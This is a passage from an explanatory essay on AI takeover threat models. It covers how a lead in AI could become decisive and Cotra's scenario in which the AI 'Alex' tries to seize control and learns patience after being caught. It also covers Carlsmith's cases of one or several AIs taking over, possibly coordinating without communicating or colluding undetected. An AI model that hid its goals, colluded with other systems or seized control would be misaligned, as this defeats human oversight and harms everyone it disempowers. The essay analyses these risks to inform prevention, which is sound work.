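He expected AI companies to pull ahead of their rivals more easily than countries do, because information leaks more from a whole economy than from one company. Britain, for example, tried to keep its early industrial machinery from spreading abroad, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out the designs. In his story, the leading companies stop publishing early in the take-off, rely on money from investors or governments, and keep using everyone else's public research. The leader is a year ahead at first and six months ahead halfway through the take-off.

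Spies would also still work at human speed. The Soviet Union had agents inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb. If research ran at 20 times the old pace, a rival that learned the leader's ideas six months late would be behind by what used to be ten years of progress. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* makes the same argument about countries, pointing out that a hundredfold speed-up in one country would not make its ideas reach other countries a hundred times faster.

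Kokotajlo later found a mistake in how he had measured leads, which the comparison with two accelerating cars illustrates. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* concludes that if most new ideas are public, keeping a three-year lead throughout a take-off is almost as hard as extending a three-year lead to thirty years would have been in the twentieth century. The leader would need some strong advantage to compensate, such as better recruits, rules that keep competitors out, or data from a growing number of users. The point about slow spies still holds, but slow spying helps the leader only with ideas that it discovers and keeps secret.

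The review also reports that Christiano agreed with part of the conclusion. He thought a major power might pull ahead and win a war easily, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that small groups often gain control of large ones. He imagined a company, probably one already controlled by its own AIs, taking over the US government through lobbying, activism and some dirty tricks.

Other work since then describes slower routes to dominance. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* asks whether the leader in AI could become dominant through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone. It argues partly that growth may keep accelerating after AGI. Accelerating growth can widen a lead, as an invented example shows. One economy is 20 per cent larger than another, and each grows at a rate proportional to its own size, starting at 2.4 and 2.0 per cent a year.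 After forty years the larger economy is six times the size of the smaller. If both had grown at the same steady rate, it would still be only 20 per cent larger. Forethought sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader from outgrowing them.

RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) tries to distinguish a leader's temporary gains from gains that reinforce themselves. Many leads fade because rivals can invest and imitate. According to the author's summary of the report, a leader can pull away in AI capabilities, in their use across the economy, or in computing infrastructure. In the report's model, an intelligence explosion is only one of three mechanisms that produce a runaway lead. A rival that catches up in the quality of its AI systems may still lack the data centres and the businesses that use those systems.

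These arguments make AI Impacts' view look too strong, though they show only that a decisive lead is possible without a jump. Part of the dispute is about measurement, because on a steep trend, a jump too small for AI Impacts to call large can still open a large gap in power. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* similarly argues that reaching superintelligence a week earlier would not automatically make the United States or China supreme, because supremacy depends on how far apart their capabilities are.

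Nuclear weapons are the main obstacle to turning such a gap into domination. Luisa Rodriguez summarises a podcast discussion in which two guests argue that nobody can rehearse a first strike against the real target, so an attacker could rarely be sure of success. If an AI helped to destroy 95 per cent of a rival's 400 warheads, 20 would remain. A cautious government would probably not take that risk, even with a lead of many years.

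### What the simple case leaves out

Cotra explicitly assumes that companies race to build the most powerful models they can and take only basic precautions against a takeover. She made both assumptions to have a starting point for discussing countermeasures, and left it to her colleague Holden Karnofsky to relax them in later posts. Her conclusion that a takeover is more likely than not is conditional on nobody doing much to prevent it, so it shouldn't be read as a forecast. *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* later used the same method to work out priorities for a developer that is also called Magma.

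The omissions matter most where early failures would change what people do. In Cotra's story, Magma may catch Alex trying to seize control and punish it, which teaches Alex to be more patient. Real developers could also publish what happened, stop training, or ask a government to step in. We can't use the story to predict which of these they would do, if any, because it fixes the developer's response in advance.

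Carlsmith's *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024), like Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky, distinguishes between having no second try and being unable to learn beforehand. People sometimes do very difficult things, such as landing on the Moon, on the first attempt after practising when less was at stake. A model with a single launch can represent the value of such practice only as a number, like the 20 per cent in the launch example.

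The model also leaves out institutions. Bostrom admits that nobody has full control over timing, and lists ways in which an attempt to pause AI could backfire. A pause might come too early and make people unwilling to try again. It could exempt military projects and move the work into secret programmes. It could also stop the training of large models while chips and algorithms continue to improve, so that AI advances explosively when the pause ends. These failures can't occur in a model with a lone developer choosing a date, so an analyst who based a policy directly on the model would miss the most likely ways for the policy to fail.

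One remedy is to write a detailed story with many actors. In a Lawfare podcast, Kokotajlo discusses AI 2040, a plan for delaying superintelligence that he wrote with others. They test the plan by "scenario scrutiny", describing in detail how it might work in practice. In their story, the United States and China make their AI research highly transparent to each other to avoid a race. Such a story can expose practical problems that a simple model leaves out, but it is less general, because each added detail makes that course of events less likely.

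### One system or many

The scenario also leaves out disasters that need more than one AI. By 2021 Kokotajlo thought the likeliest catastrophe was one in which many powerful systems turned against people at about the same time. Carlsmith sorts the possibilities by what the AIs would have to do:

- One AI could take over without any help.
- A group of AIs could take over by working together.
- Several AIs could each seize power within a short period, without any agreement, and leave people with none.
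- The same could happen over a longer period.

People can try to prevent the first case by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist any one system, and Carlsmith thinks this is worth attempting. But defending against a superintelligent hacker may require another superintelligent AI, and so may supervising an AI whose work nobody understands. The more people depend on AIs to check one another, the more damage those AIs could do by cooperating.

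AIs might also act together without communicating. A war, for example, could give many of them an opportunity to rebel at the same time. If one rebelled, others might join because they expected it to win, or because they expected people to impose stricter controls afterwards. If the attempts were months apart, people would have a better chance of dealing with one before the next began.

Many systems can restrain one another, and an error in one need not be fatal, but each additional system is another chance for something to go wrong. Whether many systems are safer than one depends on how many AIs a takeover requires and whether they share the same faults. Suppose there are ten AIs, each with a 20 per cent chance of having goals that would lead it to attempt a takeover.

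| What a takeover requires | Risk if faults are independent | Risk if all ten share the same fault |
|---|---|---|
| Any one AI is enough | 89% | 20% |
| Six of the ten must take part | 0.6% | 20% |
| All ten must take part | one in ten million | 20% |

A single AI with the same chance of bad goals would carry a 20 per cent risk. Ten AIs are far safer than one if they are truly different and no small group of them can win, but far more dangerous if any of them could win alone. If they are copies of one model, or if different companies train them in much the same way, the number makes little difference. Cotra's many copies of Alex are close to this case, so her story about one model also applies to a world with many AI systems, as long as they are all alike.

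*Paths to singleton* suggests that if one AI will end up in control, its values may be the only thing that matters, whereas with many AIs it may be more important to build institutions that keep them cooperating with one another and with people. It adds that smooth progress can still end with a single winner, for example if a leading project stops selling its AI's work and uses all of it for self-improvement. Developers would therefore have reason to get each system's goals right even in a world that starts with many systems. They would also have to find out whether different systems fail in the same way and whether they can communicate undetected, questions that do not arise for a developer with only one system.
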